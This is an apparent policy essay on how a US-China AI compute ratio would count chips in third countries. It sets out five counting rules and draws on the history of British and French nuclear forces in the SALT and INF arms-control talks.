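# Whose compute counts: allies and third countries in a US-China AI capacity ratio

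## What a compute ratio has to count

A compute ratio is a possible form of arms control for artificial intelligence (AI). Two states would agree that neither may hold more than a fixed multiple of the other's compute, the processing capacity of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A ratio of 1:1 would mean parity. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made no such agreement. To make one, they would first need a counting rule that assigns each piece of capacity to one party's total, the other's or neither. Third countries, meaning all states outside the agreement, including allies of either party, complicate the count because they make many of the chips and host many of the data centres that hold them.

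In a hypothetical case, an American cloud company owns 100,000 AI chips in Abu Dhabi. A Taiwanese factory made them, and the company rents them to a firm in Singapore whose parent company is in Shanghai. It is unclear which country's total should include these chips. The American company can sell or move them, the Emirati authorities can cut the power or lock the building, and the models that run on them belong to a Chinese group. American and Chinese negotiators would each have good reason to attribute the chips to the other's country.

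### Chips, fabs, data centers and clouds

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) divides the supply chain into four steps. Some companies design and sell the chips, and Nvidia, based in California, is far ahead of the others. Other companies manufacture the chips in factories called fabs, a step that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates. A third group installs the chips in data centers, large buildings that hold thousands of them and draw megawatts of power. The last group uses this computing capacity to develop AI models or run them for customers.

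One company can take several of these steps, but often different companies do, mainly because of the cloud. Governments run scientific supercomputers, mostly for academic and military work, and firms such as Meta own private clusters. Public cloud providers rent capacity on demand to anyone who pays. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead that market, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are the large Chinese providers. Each groups its data centers into "cloud regions", clusters of linked buildings near a city, and customers pick the region where their work will run. A developer can therefore use thousands of chips it doesn't own in a country where it has no office.

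### Units, stocks and flows

Chips differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total processing speed. The H100 was Nvidia's best chip for training AI in 2023. A chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 of them count as 50,000.

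In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted 27 cloud regions with GPUs in China and 22 in the United States. But eight of the American regions offered the H100 and none of the Chinese ones did; most of China's relied on the V100, a chip from 2017. Adjusting for speed would almost certainly have put the United States ahead. The researchers warn, however, against treating compute as a uniform commodity. A chip that excels at one kind of task can do badly at another, and memory and cluster size also matter. Older chips may be adequate for answering users' questions but poor for training a new model, so two governments could argue for a long time just over how many older chips should count as one new one.

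They would also have to choose between a stock and a flow. The stock is everything installed on a given date. The flow is what each side adds in a year. Simple bookkeeping connects them:

stock next year = stock this year + new chips − retired chips

Suppose one side has 10 million H100-equivalents and the other has 2 million, a ratio of 5:1, and neither retires any. If a treaty allows each side to add 2 million a year, the ratio falls to 3:1 after one year (12 million to 4 million) and to about 1.7:1 after five (20 million to 12 million). It keeps approaching 1:1 but never reaches it, because the gap stays at 8 million. To hold the stock at 5:1 instead, the larger side would have to add five for every one the smaller side adds. Negotiators could call the first deal "parity" and the second "a fixed ratio", and the stock ratios under the two deals would move further apart every year.

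The choice between limiting stocks and limiting flows also determines which third countries are relevant. A limit on stocks concerns states that host data centers, such as the United Arab Emirates, while a limit on flows concerns states that make chips, above all Taiwan. Taiwan's fabs would add little to a count of installed capacity.

### Five counting rules

The simplest rule assigns capacity by territory, to the state where the chips physically are. An Alibaba data center in Singapore would count for Singapore, and so for neither party. Territory is also the usual legal basis for controlling a data center, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, and inspectors can locate a building. But a party could escape a territorial limit by building abroad. It is also not always clear which territory should count for which state. Lehdonvirta and colleagues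 list Hong Kong separately from China because its legal system is partly separate. A treaty would have to decide whether to do the same, in wording both governments could sign, and Taiwan would be even harder to settle.

Counting by owner assigns a data center's capacity to the owner's home country, wherever the data center is. The rule has to look to the ultimate parent company, or owners could avoid it by holding data centers through foreign subsidiaries. If a Beijing group owns a Singapore holding company, which owns a Malaysian company with a data center in Johor, the capacity counts as Chinese. International law gives this approach some support, since a state may claim jurisdiction over its nationals abroad, including companies. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

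Data on who operates data centers abroad give a rough idea of how much the owner rule would change. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the researchers use as a rough proxy for capacity. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value, though these figures probably understate their share because public data on them are thin. The operator is not always the owner, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, so treaty inspectors would need far better records than those available to the public.

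A rule based on the user assigns capacity to the customer's country, regardless of where the building is or who owns it. If a Japanese carmaker trains a model on Google's chips in Iowa, the capacity counts for Japan for as long as the job lasts. Of the five rules, this one comes closest to measuring what a rival presumably worries about, which is who gets the models. It is also the most awkward to apply. Rented capacity depends on time as well as the number of chips, so 100,000 chips rented for three months come to 25,000 chip-years. A customer could also let its lease lapse the day before an inspection. Usually only the cloud company knows who is using what. Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier proposals, suggest that operators could keep records and check AI companies' commitments on behalf of governments, in which case a treaty between states would rely on evidence from private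 firms.

Another approach counts chips toward any state that could switch them off or seize them, regardless of who owns or uses them. If a Chinese company has a data center in Thailand, Beijing could order the company to shut it down, and the Thai police could seize the servers. A state that seizes chips may be able to use them, while one that can only switch them off denies them to others and gains no capacity. Because two states can hold such powers over the same machines, national totals under this rule could add up to more than the world has. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. Contracts also matter. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm and OpenAI that promise a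 customer's country more control over infrastructure and data, and who can switch the chips off may vary from one product to the next.

Finally, a treaty could count by bloc, adding the capacity of a party's allies to its own. A British government supercomputer would then count toward the American total. The rule needs a list of each side's allies, and the two lists would differ greatly because the United States has a large network of formal alliances and China does not. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries in July 2026. But a government's decision to join a body for sharing AI would be weak grounds for counting every data center in its country as Chinese.

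The Abu Dhabi chips end up in a different place under almost every rule:

| Counting rule | Fact that decides it | Where the chips count |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The data center is in the United Arab Emirates | Neither party |
| Owner | The company is American | United States |
| User | The customer is in Singapore, its parent in Shanghai | China if the rule reaches the parent; otherwise neither |
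| Power to switch off or seize | Washington can give orders to the owner; Abu Dhabi can seize the site | United States, if orders to the owner are enough; neither, if seizure is the test |
| Bloc | The Emirates may or may not be on the American list | United States if they are; otherwise another rule has to decide |

Moving the 100,000 chips from the American column to the Chinese one changes the gap between the totals by 200,000, so even a single large site would be worth arguing over. Negotiators could also combine the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying?* describes the European Union's Cloud and AI Development Act as having four tiers that combine European ownership with location, with requirements that vary by how sensitive the infrastructure is.

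### Research on compute sovereignty

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) is the closest empirical work on these distinctions, though it studies how far a country controls the compute it depends on. It separates three levels: the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the chip vendors. It surveys nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market, three each from the United States, China and Europe.

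ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips, spread over 33 countries. The United States had 26 of these regions and China had 22. The other 84, nearly two-thirds, were in third countries, including 27 in the European Union. Counting regions gives a fair estimate of how many places a treaty would have to deal with, but it measures capacity poorly because regions vary enormously in size. Experts whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed for the earlier census generally thought that American regions held more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere.

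In the survey, only the United States, China and a handful of European states host data centers run by domestic companies. Counting compute by owner instead of by territory would therefore probably move most of those 84 regions into the American or Chinese column. The survey left out small local clouds, which partly explains why it found so few other owners.

Counting compute by the third level, the vendor's nationality, would be strange. Nvidia supplied most of the chips, so the United States would get credit for Nvidia hardware used in China. The vendor's nationality matters more for the flow of new chips, because the vendor's government can stop the next shipment. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the most relevant level depends on what a government is trying to achieve, and the same seems true of a ratio. A state that fears a rival's training runs will want to count compute by who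 uses it, while territory is the better measure for a state that fears the hardware will be seized in a crisis.

### The state of US-China talks in December 2026

The United States and China are not yet negotiating a compute ratio. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reported. But just before receiving President Xi Jinping at the White House, President Donald Trump wrote publicly that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same view.

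The visit produced a text from each government. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The governments agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that these are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. She doesn't consider them arms control, because they include no way to verify or enforce compliance and would leave the balance of AI power unchanged.

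Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI stays under human control. The account does not mention compute, chips or a further round of the AI dialogue. Bessent gave the most specific news the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how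 the understanding would work. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

There is no compute ratio, and no government is known to have proposed one. The existing limits are American and one-sided. Washington licenses sales of AI chips to China, which limits the flow of chips, and Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. On November 16 the Commerce Department also tightened rules on chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power, in effect regulating chips by who uses them. Xi had made looser chip controls one of his main requests in September, according to Roytburg. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute was still open after Shenzhen. Any talks on a ratio would start with one side already restricting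 the other's supply.

The politics of a US-China agreement on AI are unpromising. In *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thought a formal agreement of any kind "may be near impossible". The same story covers a September essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing AI development and keeping the chip restrictions on China. He said a global slowdown would require China's cooperation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook". Still, a slowdown binding both countries would need to limit something measurable, and compute is an obvious candidate.

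### Why look at nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem when they negotiated limits on their nuclear missiles, because Britain and France, both American allies, had nuclear forces of their own. From 1969 Soviet negotiators wanted those forces taken into account, and the argument lasted, on and off, for eighteen years. The record shows what the side facing a third party's weapons demands, what the allies say about being counted, and which compromises get a treaty signed.

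The comparison has weak points, all of which come from the nature of chips. A British missile submarine belonged to Britain, sailed from a British port and took its orders from London, even though its missiles were American-built. Because Britain was owner, host and user, the dispute was only about whether an ally's weapons belonged in the American total. For the chips in Abu Dhabi, analysts have to decide whose they are before they can decide whether to count them in a bloc's total.

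Chips are also commercial goods that mostly belong to private companies, so a ratio would cap the property of firms, some of them from countries that never signed the agreement. Owners can ship the hardware elsewhere, and customers can move their work to another cloud region without moving any chips. A count of rented compute could therefore be out of date within days, whereas a count of submarines stayed accurate for years. The Soviet complaint also rested on British and French missiles being aimed at Soviet territory, whereas a data center in the Gulf has no target, and the same chips may serve a bank and an army's contractor on the same day.

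## British and French submarines in the SALT talks, 1969 to 1979

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 with only American and Soviet delegations. Britain was completing a fleet of four submarines, each with 16 Polaris missiles bought from the United States. France was building submarines armed with its own missiles and had pulled out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966. *Arms Control and British and French Nuclear Forces* (Schroeder, 1987), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, traces how Soviet negotiators tried to get credit for these submarines. They raised the matter on and off for ten years, but neither of the resulting agreements on offensive weapons mentions Britain or France.

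### What counted as strategic

The talks covered only strategic weapons, so the definition of "strategic" determined which weapons counted. The Soviet delegation proposed that it mean any weapon able to strike the territory of either superpower. This definition included British and French missiles, as well as what negotiators called forward-based systems, American weapons stationed in or around Europe and close enough to hit the Soviet Union. It excluded Soviet missiles that could reach Western Europe but not the United States.

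The United States had promised to defend allies overseas, in Western Europe and Japan, whereas the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbors. This difference made it hard to equate one side's weapons with the other's, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

The American delegation responded with a criterion based on range. Under a statement that both delegations initialed in 1972, a land-based missile counted only if it could fly farther than the shortest distance between the northeastern border of the continental United States and the northwestern border of the continental Soviet Union. The SALT II treaty later set that distance at 5,500 kilometers. The limit did not cover medium-range missiles or fighter-bombers at West German airfields.

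The limits on submarine missiles had no range test, so range could not settle whether British and French submarines counted. Britain's Polaris missiles came from the same American program as missiles that did count, and were excluded only because Britain owned them. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviet delegation that third countries' forces were beyond the scope of the talks and that Washington would not harm its allies' interests to get an agreement. In the terms set out earlier for compute, Smith was defending a count by owner, while the Soviet delegation wanted something close to a count by bloc. Smith also warned President Richard Nixon in a letter that the issue appealed to Moscow because it might divide the United States from its allies.

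At first the Soviet negotiators seemed less worried about Britain and France than about China. They talked of "provocative attacks" by third countries that might drag the superpowers into a nuclear war. According to Schroeder, their main complaint about Britain and France was that the United States could get around a treaty by giving restricted weapons to its allies. They cited a 1957 American proposal to put ballistic missiles in West Germany, a later plan for a multilateral NATO nuclear force, and the Polaris sale. They therefore asked for a ban on transfers. Smith recalled that they stopped pressing for one as a comprehensive treaty on offensive weapons became less likely.

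### Fifty submarines and 800 launchers

By the spring of 1972 the two governments had settled for a five-year Interim Agreement that would freeze the number of missile launchers on each side. On May 17, nine days before the signing, the Soviet chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, made a unilateral statement about submarines. NTI's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* reproduces it alongside the treaty text. He said the Soviet Union agreed that the United States and its NATO allies could have up to 50 modern missile submarines between them, with up to 800 launchers. Of these, 41 submarines and 656 launchers were American.

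Subtracting the American share leaves 9 submarines and 144 launchers for the allies, or 16 launchers per boat. Britain's four boats account for 64 of the launchers, so the other five boats and 80 launchers can only have been French. France had only one such submarine in service at the time, so Semenov's figure was a ceiling that left some room to build.

The agreement itself had separate limits for the two parties and none for anyone else. The United States could have up to 44 modern submarines and 710 launchers, the Soviet Union up to 62 and 950. Adding Semenov's allied boats to the American limit narrows the gap considerably:

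| | Submarines | Launchers |
|---|---|---|
| American limit | 44 | 710 |
| British and French boats, from Semenov's figures | 9 | 144 |
| American limit plus allies | 53 | 854 |
| Soviet limit | 62 | 950 |
| Soviet lead over the United States alone | 18 | 240 |
| Soviet lead over all three | 9 | 96 |

Counting British and French submarines would have cut the Soviet lead over the United States by half in submarines and by 60% in launchers, but the Soviet Union would still have been ahead of the three Western fleets combined.

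The table uses the limits, but the United States did not plan to build up to its own. For each launcher above 656, it had to retire an older one. At a meeting with American officials in the Kremlin on May 25, Leonid Smirnov, a deputy head of the Soviet government, summed up the American share as 41 submarines plus three "you would not use". The American record of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversations*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, shows no objection from Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The 41 American submarines and 9 allied ones add up to the 50 in Semenov's statement.

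Semenov also claimed that if America's NATO allies came to have more modern submarines than they had in service or under construction on the day of signature, the Soviet Union could raise its own limit by the same number. Only the number of submarines counted, so Britain or France could have put better missiles in the submarines they already had without giving the Soviet Union a right to more.

Smith rejected the statement on May 24, telling Semenov that the United States did not accept "the validity of the considerations" in it. On May 26, the day Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the agreement, Semenov repeated the statement and Smith rejected it again. The reopener was therefore only a Soviet declaration. If France had launched extra submarines and Moscow had answered with a 63rd boat, Washington would have called that a violation. The treaty did allow Moscow to withdraw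 on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

### Whether the higher Soviet ceiling was compensation

Semenov had said that the submarine limits "only partially" compensated the Soviet Union, which implies that they gave it some compensation. Some Western writers agreed that they did. Eric Grove argued in a 1986 article, which Schroeder cites, that Washington had allowed the Soviet lead partly as a tacit answer to Soviet concerns about British and French missiles.

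The best evidence for a reading like Grove's comes from Kissinger. At the Kremlin meeting he told Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that the Soviet Union would end up with about 50% more submarines than the United States and 300 more missiles. He called this "a compensation for geographic inequality". Brezhnev took the same view two years later. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from March 1974 records him telling Kissinger that the Soviet Union had received seven additional submarines to compensate for "the geographical factor". Kissinger asked which seven he meant but did not dispute the explanation. Brezhnev probably meant the difference between the 48 modern submarines that Moscow said it already had in service or under construction and the 41 American ones.

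Kissinger's reference to geography most likely meant the American submarine bases abroad, rather than allied submarines. Those bases put American boats nearer to their patrol areas than Soviet boats sailing from home. Semenov's statement combined the complaints about bases and allied submarines but gave more weight to the bases, which he wanted the next round of talks to eliminate. The instructions from Moscow that Kissinger (1972) wired to Smith on May 17 also named the bases as the primary issue. Kissinger's remark therefore shows that he was willing to justify the Soviet lead by geography, but not that he agreed to compensate the Soviet Union for British and French boats.

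Kissinger also had his own explanation of the number 62, which counted no allied submarines. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 41 to 43 modern submarines. Converting the launchers on its older submarines would bring the total to 48, and converting its oldest land-based missiles as well would bring it to 62. Kissinger had given these figures to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and Brezhnev later handed him a paper that listed 62 submarines and 950 launchers. On May 25, Kissinger told the Soviet side that he "totally" rejected how they had arrived at 48 and didn't care how they had arrived at 62.

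Schroeder complicates this account slightly by noting that the paper Brezhnev gave Kissinger in Moscow that April contained basically the same elements as the later Semenov statement. Kissinger therefore knew the Soviet reasoning about a month before the signing and still accepted the figures. His acceptance is consistent with tacit compensation, but also with his wanting those figures and not minding how the Soviets justified them.

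American officials defended the unequal limits on the simpler ground that the Soviet Union was building submarines and the United States was not. *Special SALT BriefNotes May 1972* (1972) puts Soviet production at eight or nine submarines a year, while the next American type could not be launched before 1978 even with maximum effort. At that rate the Soviet navy could have added 40 or more boats during the five-year agreement, so a limit of 62 was a constraint.

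This defense depended on the Soviet Union having to scrap something for each new boat, and Kissinger fought hard over the starting number. In *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Kissinger (1972) told Smith that the Soviet base should be about 41 to 43 submarines, "which corresponds to real situation". A base of 48 would have let Moscow build several boats without retiring any old ones. The negotiators finally set the base at 740 launchers, counting those on all nuclear-powered submarines, including old ones. The Soviet Union could add another 210, up to the limit of 950, only by replacing older launchers.

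Part of the dispute over the limits came from American intelligence's uncertainty about the Soviet Union's own fleet and had nothing to do with Britain or France. An earlier staff paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian discusses 12 boats in Soviet construction halls that might each carry 12 or 16 launchers, and it acknowledges that Washington had confused Moscow with "specific, but inflated figures".

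*Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, gives a less flattering explanation. It argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal before the 1972 election and did not much care about the details. In his memoirs, Kissinger denied that a deadline had rushed him and said he had used Brezhnev's deadline to pressure the Soviets.

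Allied submarines can explain at most part of the gap, since the Soviet limit was nine boats higher than the American and allied figures combined. Schroeder concludes that the United States never consciously conceded compensation for British and French forces, and the conversations from 1972 and 1974 are consistent with that. But the agreement gave no reasons for its numbers, so Semenov could present the Soviet lead as partial compensation for NATO's submarines, and Kissinger could tell Congress that every extra Soviet boat replaced an older weapon.

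### The Jackson amendment and the Vladivostok formula

Many in Congress disliked the unequal limits, whatever the reason for them. The gap in land-based missiles was even larger, with 1,618 Soviet launchers to 1,054 American, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, attached an amendment to the September 1972 resolution approving the Interim Agreement. In it, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental strategic forces than the Soviet Union.

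The amendment was a request, but any future treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so the administration had to take it seriously. The amendment compared American forces with Soviet ones and left out those of allies. A higher Soviet limit would therefore count as American inferiority, even if the whole difference was meant to offset British and French submarines. Grove thought the amendment had ruled out repeating the concession he saw in the 1972 agreement.

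American negotiators entered SALT II seeking equal numbers, and the Soviet side again proposed including forward-based systems, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). In March 1974 Brezhnev showed Kissinger a map of American submarines, aircraft carriers and air bases within range of the Soviet Union, and complained that the United States refused to take forward-based systems into account. Kissinger replied that the submarines were already counted and that the aircraft were a separate problem.

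Brezhnev also suggested extending the 1972 limits to 1980. Kissinger told him that this was "quite impossible" in the United States and would strengthen Jackson. For a few days they tried instead to balance the unequal launcher limits by setting how many missiles each side could fit with MIRVs (multiple warheads that can each hit a different target). Kissinger had suggested 1,000 such missiles for the United States and 600 for the Soviet Union. Brezhnev's last offer, recorded in another *Memorandum of Conversation* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, was 1,100 for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union. He added that the Soviet Union was entitled to bring up American weapons in the Mediterranean, which the 1972 agreement had left out, but that he wasn't doing so now.

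Brezhnev and the new American president, Gerald Ford, abandoned this search for offsetting inequalities when they met in Vladivostok in November 1974. They agreed that each side could have a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Brezhnev accepted equal totals and dropped the demand to count British and French forces and American forward-based systems. Ford agreed to include heavy bombers, in which the United States was ahead, and dropped the demand for cuts in the Soviet Union's heavy missiles, the very large land-based missiles that American planners saw as the greatest threat to American land-based missiles.

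Firmage and Henry, in a law article on the agreement, counted the omission of British and French forces among its short-term advantages for the United States. The journalist Strobe Talbott later wrote that Soviet officials regarded the heavy missiles they had kept as compensation for those forces and for the forward-based systems. Schroeder points out that Talbott gives no source for this. Kissinger told reporters on November 24 that there was "no compensation for forward-based systems and no other compensations". The heavy missiles were certainly part of the bargain, but whether they compensated for the allied submarines in particular depends on how one matches the two sides' concessions, since each made several at once.

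A wider count had also made it easier for Brezhnev to ignore the allied submarines, because the total included land-based missiles and bombers. Semenov's 144 launchers equaled 20% of the American submarine launcher limit in 1972, but only 6% of the 2,400 launchers and bombers allowed at Vladivostok (including Britain's and France's other nuclear weapons would raise that figure). A similar effect seems likely with compute, since a third country's data centers might be a large share of a narrow category, such as clusters of the newest training chips, but a small share of all AI chips.

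### The doctrine of equal security

Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, signed SALT II with Brezhnev in Vienna on June 18, 1979. The treaty kept the limit of 2,400 for each side and lowered it to 2,250 from 1981. The preamble, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), refers to "the principle of equality and equal security". American readers could take this to describe the equal limits, but Soviet officials used "equal security" to mean a doctrine that would have justified unequal limits.

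Under the Soviet doctrine, a state's forces should be measured against those of all its adversaries together, so the Soviet Union was entitled to as many nuclear weapons as the United States, Britain, France and China combined. The Soviet writer V. K. Sobakin, whose book Schroeder examines, traced the principle to a joint Soviet-American statement of 1961, which said that disarmament should give no state "or group of states" a military advantage. That wording lends some support to counting alliances. Sobakin also borrowed from Charles Gellner, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service. Gellner wrote in 1983 that the Soviet case for departing from strict numerical equality was that the Soviet Union had other nuclear-armed enemies and the United States did not.

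There is an intuitive case for counting British and French missiles with American ones. A Soviet general planning for war with NATO had to expect all of them, and a city would have suffered much the same damage whichever country's missile hit it. Soviet writers also found some Western support for counting the forces together. In the Ottawa Declaration of June 1974, NATO governments, including the American one, recognized that the British and French forces had a deterrent role of their own that strengthened the alliance. Western governments were thus treating the two forces as part of NATO's strength when they discussed deterrence, but as a matter for Britain and France alone when they discussed limits.

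Critics replied that equal security amounted to Soviet superiority. If the Soviet Union matched all its adversaries together, it would have more weapons than any one of them, including the United States, and the smaller countries would have to rely on an ally that had agreed to a smaller arsenal than the Soviet Union's. French officials rejected the demand partly for this reason. Schroeder also objects on moral grounds that the doctrine would reward the Soviet Union for behavior that had made other countries want nuclear weapons.

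The forces' independence was also disputed. France decided on the use of its weapons alone, and Britain reserved the right to do so if its supreme national interests were at stake. Neither government had authorized Washington to bargain over them. Soviet writers answered that what mattered was which side a weapon was on. They pointed to the mutual defense commitments in the North Atlantic and Brussels treaties, and dismissed the ambiguity in French doctrine as deliberate. Western officials also argued that the two arsenals were too small to upset the balance. Sobakin replied by citing Britain's own defense statement for 1980, which had stressed how much damage even modest forces could do.

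A further difficulty appears if both sides claim the same right. Write S for Soviet forces, U for American forces, A for the British and French forces together and C for China's. Equal security for the Soviet Union requires

S = U + A + C

Suppose that the United States also asks to offset China, as it might if Chinese missiles could reach American cities:

U = S + C

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A + 2C = 0, which is impossible unless Britain, France and China have no weapons. Under this doctrine, the two parties can agree on a treaty only if one claims an allowance and the other gives up its own. A compute ratio would have the same problem if Washington and Beijing each asked to offset chips in third countries that it regarded as on the other's side or as a threat to both.

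At Vladivostok and again in Vienna, the Soviet Union set aside the numbers the doctrine implied, but it did not give up the doctrine. In the 1980s it invoked the doctrine again to demand 162 missiles to match British and French ones.

### The promise not to circumvent

Soviet negotiators had also returned to their earlier concern about transfers, and wanted SALT II to forbid the parties to give restricted weapons to other states. The American side refused, and the two governments settled on a non-circumvention clause, Article XII. Each side promises not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states" or by any other means. Article XIII forbids the parties to take on conflicting international obligations. Neither article mentions transfers or defines circumvention.

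European governments worried about how Moscow might interpret that silence. Britain's submarines were due to wear out in the 1990s, and it could not easily replace their missiles without American help. If the United States had reached its own limit and then sold Britain 64 new missiles, Soviet officials could have argued that it was adding to the Western total through another state. They could have made the same argument about spare parts and designs for the existing Polaris force, or about the cruise missile technology that interested several European governments. Even a weak legal case might have made a cautious American president hesitate to approve such transfers.

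Washington tried to settle the matter in June 1979 with a statement to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body. It described Article XII as only spelling out an obligation that comes with any treaty. According to the statement, the article would not disturb existing cooperation with the allies or prevent the United States from helping them modernize their forces, and Washington would consider requests for weapons and technology case by case. The Soviet Union had not agreed to this American interpretation.

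Nobody ever tested it in a dispute under a treaty in force, because the Senate never approved SALT II. In 1980 the United States agreed to sell Britain the Trident missile, and Britain later chose a more advanced version. Schroeder, writing before the new submarines were built, expected the change to increase British strategic warheads from 128 to 512 while the number of launchers stayed at 64, with 16 on each of four boats. A treaty that counted Britain's launchers would have recorded no change, so counting allied launchers alone would not have given Moscow what it wanted from a ban on transfers.

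By then Soviet officials were already looking past SALT II. Paul Warnke, Carter's chief arms control official, had promised in January 1978 that this round "at least" would remain strictly bilateral, which left open whether the next would be. At the Vienna summit Brezhnev told Carter that other countries would have to take part in SALT III. Carter recalls in his memoirs that he asked Gromyko at a banquet whether he was serious about including France, Britain and China. Carter offered to be responsible for France and Britain if Gromyko would be responsible for China, which had been a Soviet adversary for well over a decade, and Gromyko threw up his hands in mock horror.

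## British, French and German missiles in the INF talks, 1981 to 1987

Negotiations on long-range weapons resumed in 1982, but not under the name SALT III. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had opened separate talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which eventually covered land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. Soviet negotiators now specified exactly how much compensation they wanted for British and French missiles, and they revised the figure several times. The treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 included no such compensation.

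### SS-20s, Pershing IIs and cruise missiles

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. Its range of 5,000 kilometers threatened Western Europe but not the continental United States. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American single-warhead missiles in response, starting in late 1983, and to offer negotiations in the meantime. West Germany would take 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles. The other 464 were cruise missiles, which fly low and much more slowly, and they would go to West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The Pershing II alarmed Soviet leaders most because it could reach its targets in under 15 minutes. Gorbachev later said the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head" (quoted in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021).

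NATO had also decided in 1979 that the United States should keep allied weapons out of the talks and not negotiate any compensation for them, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), an official American history. On November 18, 1981, Reagan proposed what became known as the zero option. The United States would cancel its planned deployment of 572 missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and older SS-4s and SS-5s, which were already deployed.

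### How a ceiling of 300 left the United States 45

Soviet negotiators replied that Europe already had a balance, with about 1,000 medium-range missiles and aircraft on each side. They reached that figure for the West by including British and French forces. They proposed that each side come down to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990, counting weapons with a range of at least 1,000 kilometers that were in Europe or intended for use there. Of NATO's 300, they assigned 255 to Britain and France, which left the United States with

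300 − 255 = 45

Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* pointed out in early 1983 that none of the 45 could have been new missiles, because another part of the proposal banned Pershing IIs and cruise missiles. The United States would therefore have kept 45 aircraft. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that this limit would also have gutted NATO's conventional defenses, since the same planes carried ordinary bombs.

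The 255 British and French weapons included 162 missiles, so the other 93 must have been aircraft. The 162 missiles became the basis of the Soviet position for the next two years:

| Force | Missiles |
|---|---|
| British Polaris, on four submarines with 16 each | 64 |
| French submarine missiles, on five submarines with 16 each | 80 |
| French land-based missiles in the southeast of the country | 18 |
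| Total | 162 |

The submarine missiles total 144, the number of allied launchers implied by the Soviet statement of 1972. Soviet negotiators had called them strategic then, but now called them medium-range weapons that belonged to a separate European balance. Schroeder describes this as a "no lose" approach, since Moscow could demand compensation in either set of talks by changing the label. The new label did have some physical basis, because the main French submarine missile flew about 3,000 kilometers, well inside the range that the INF talks covered.

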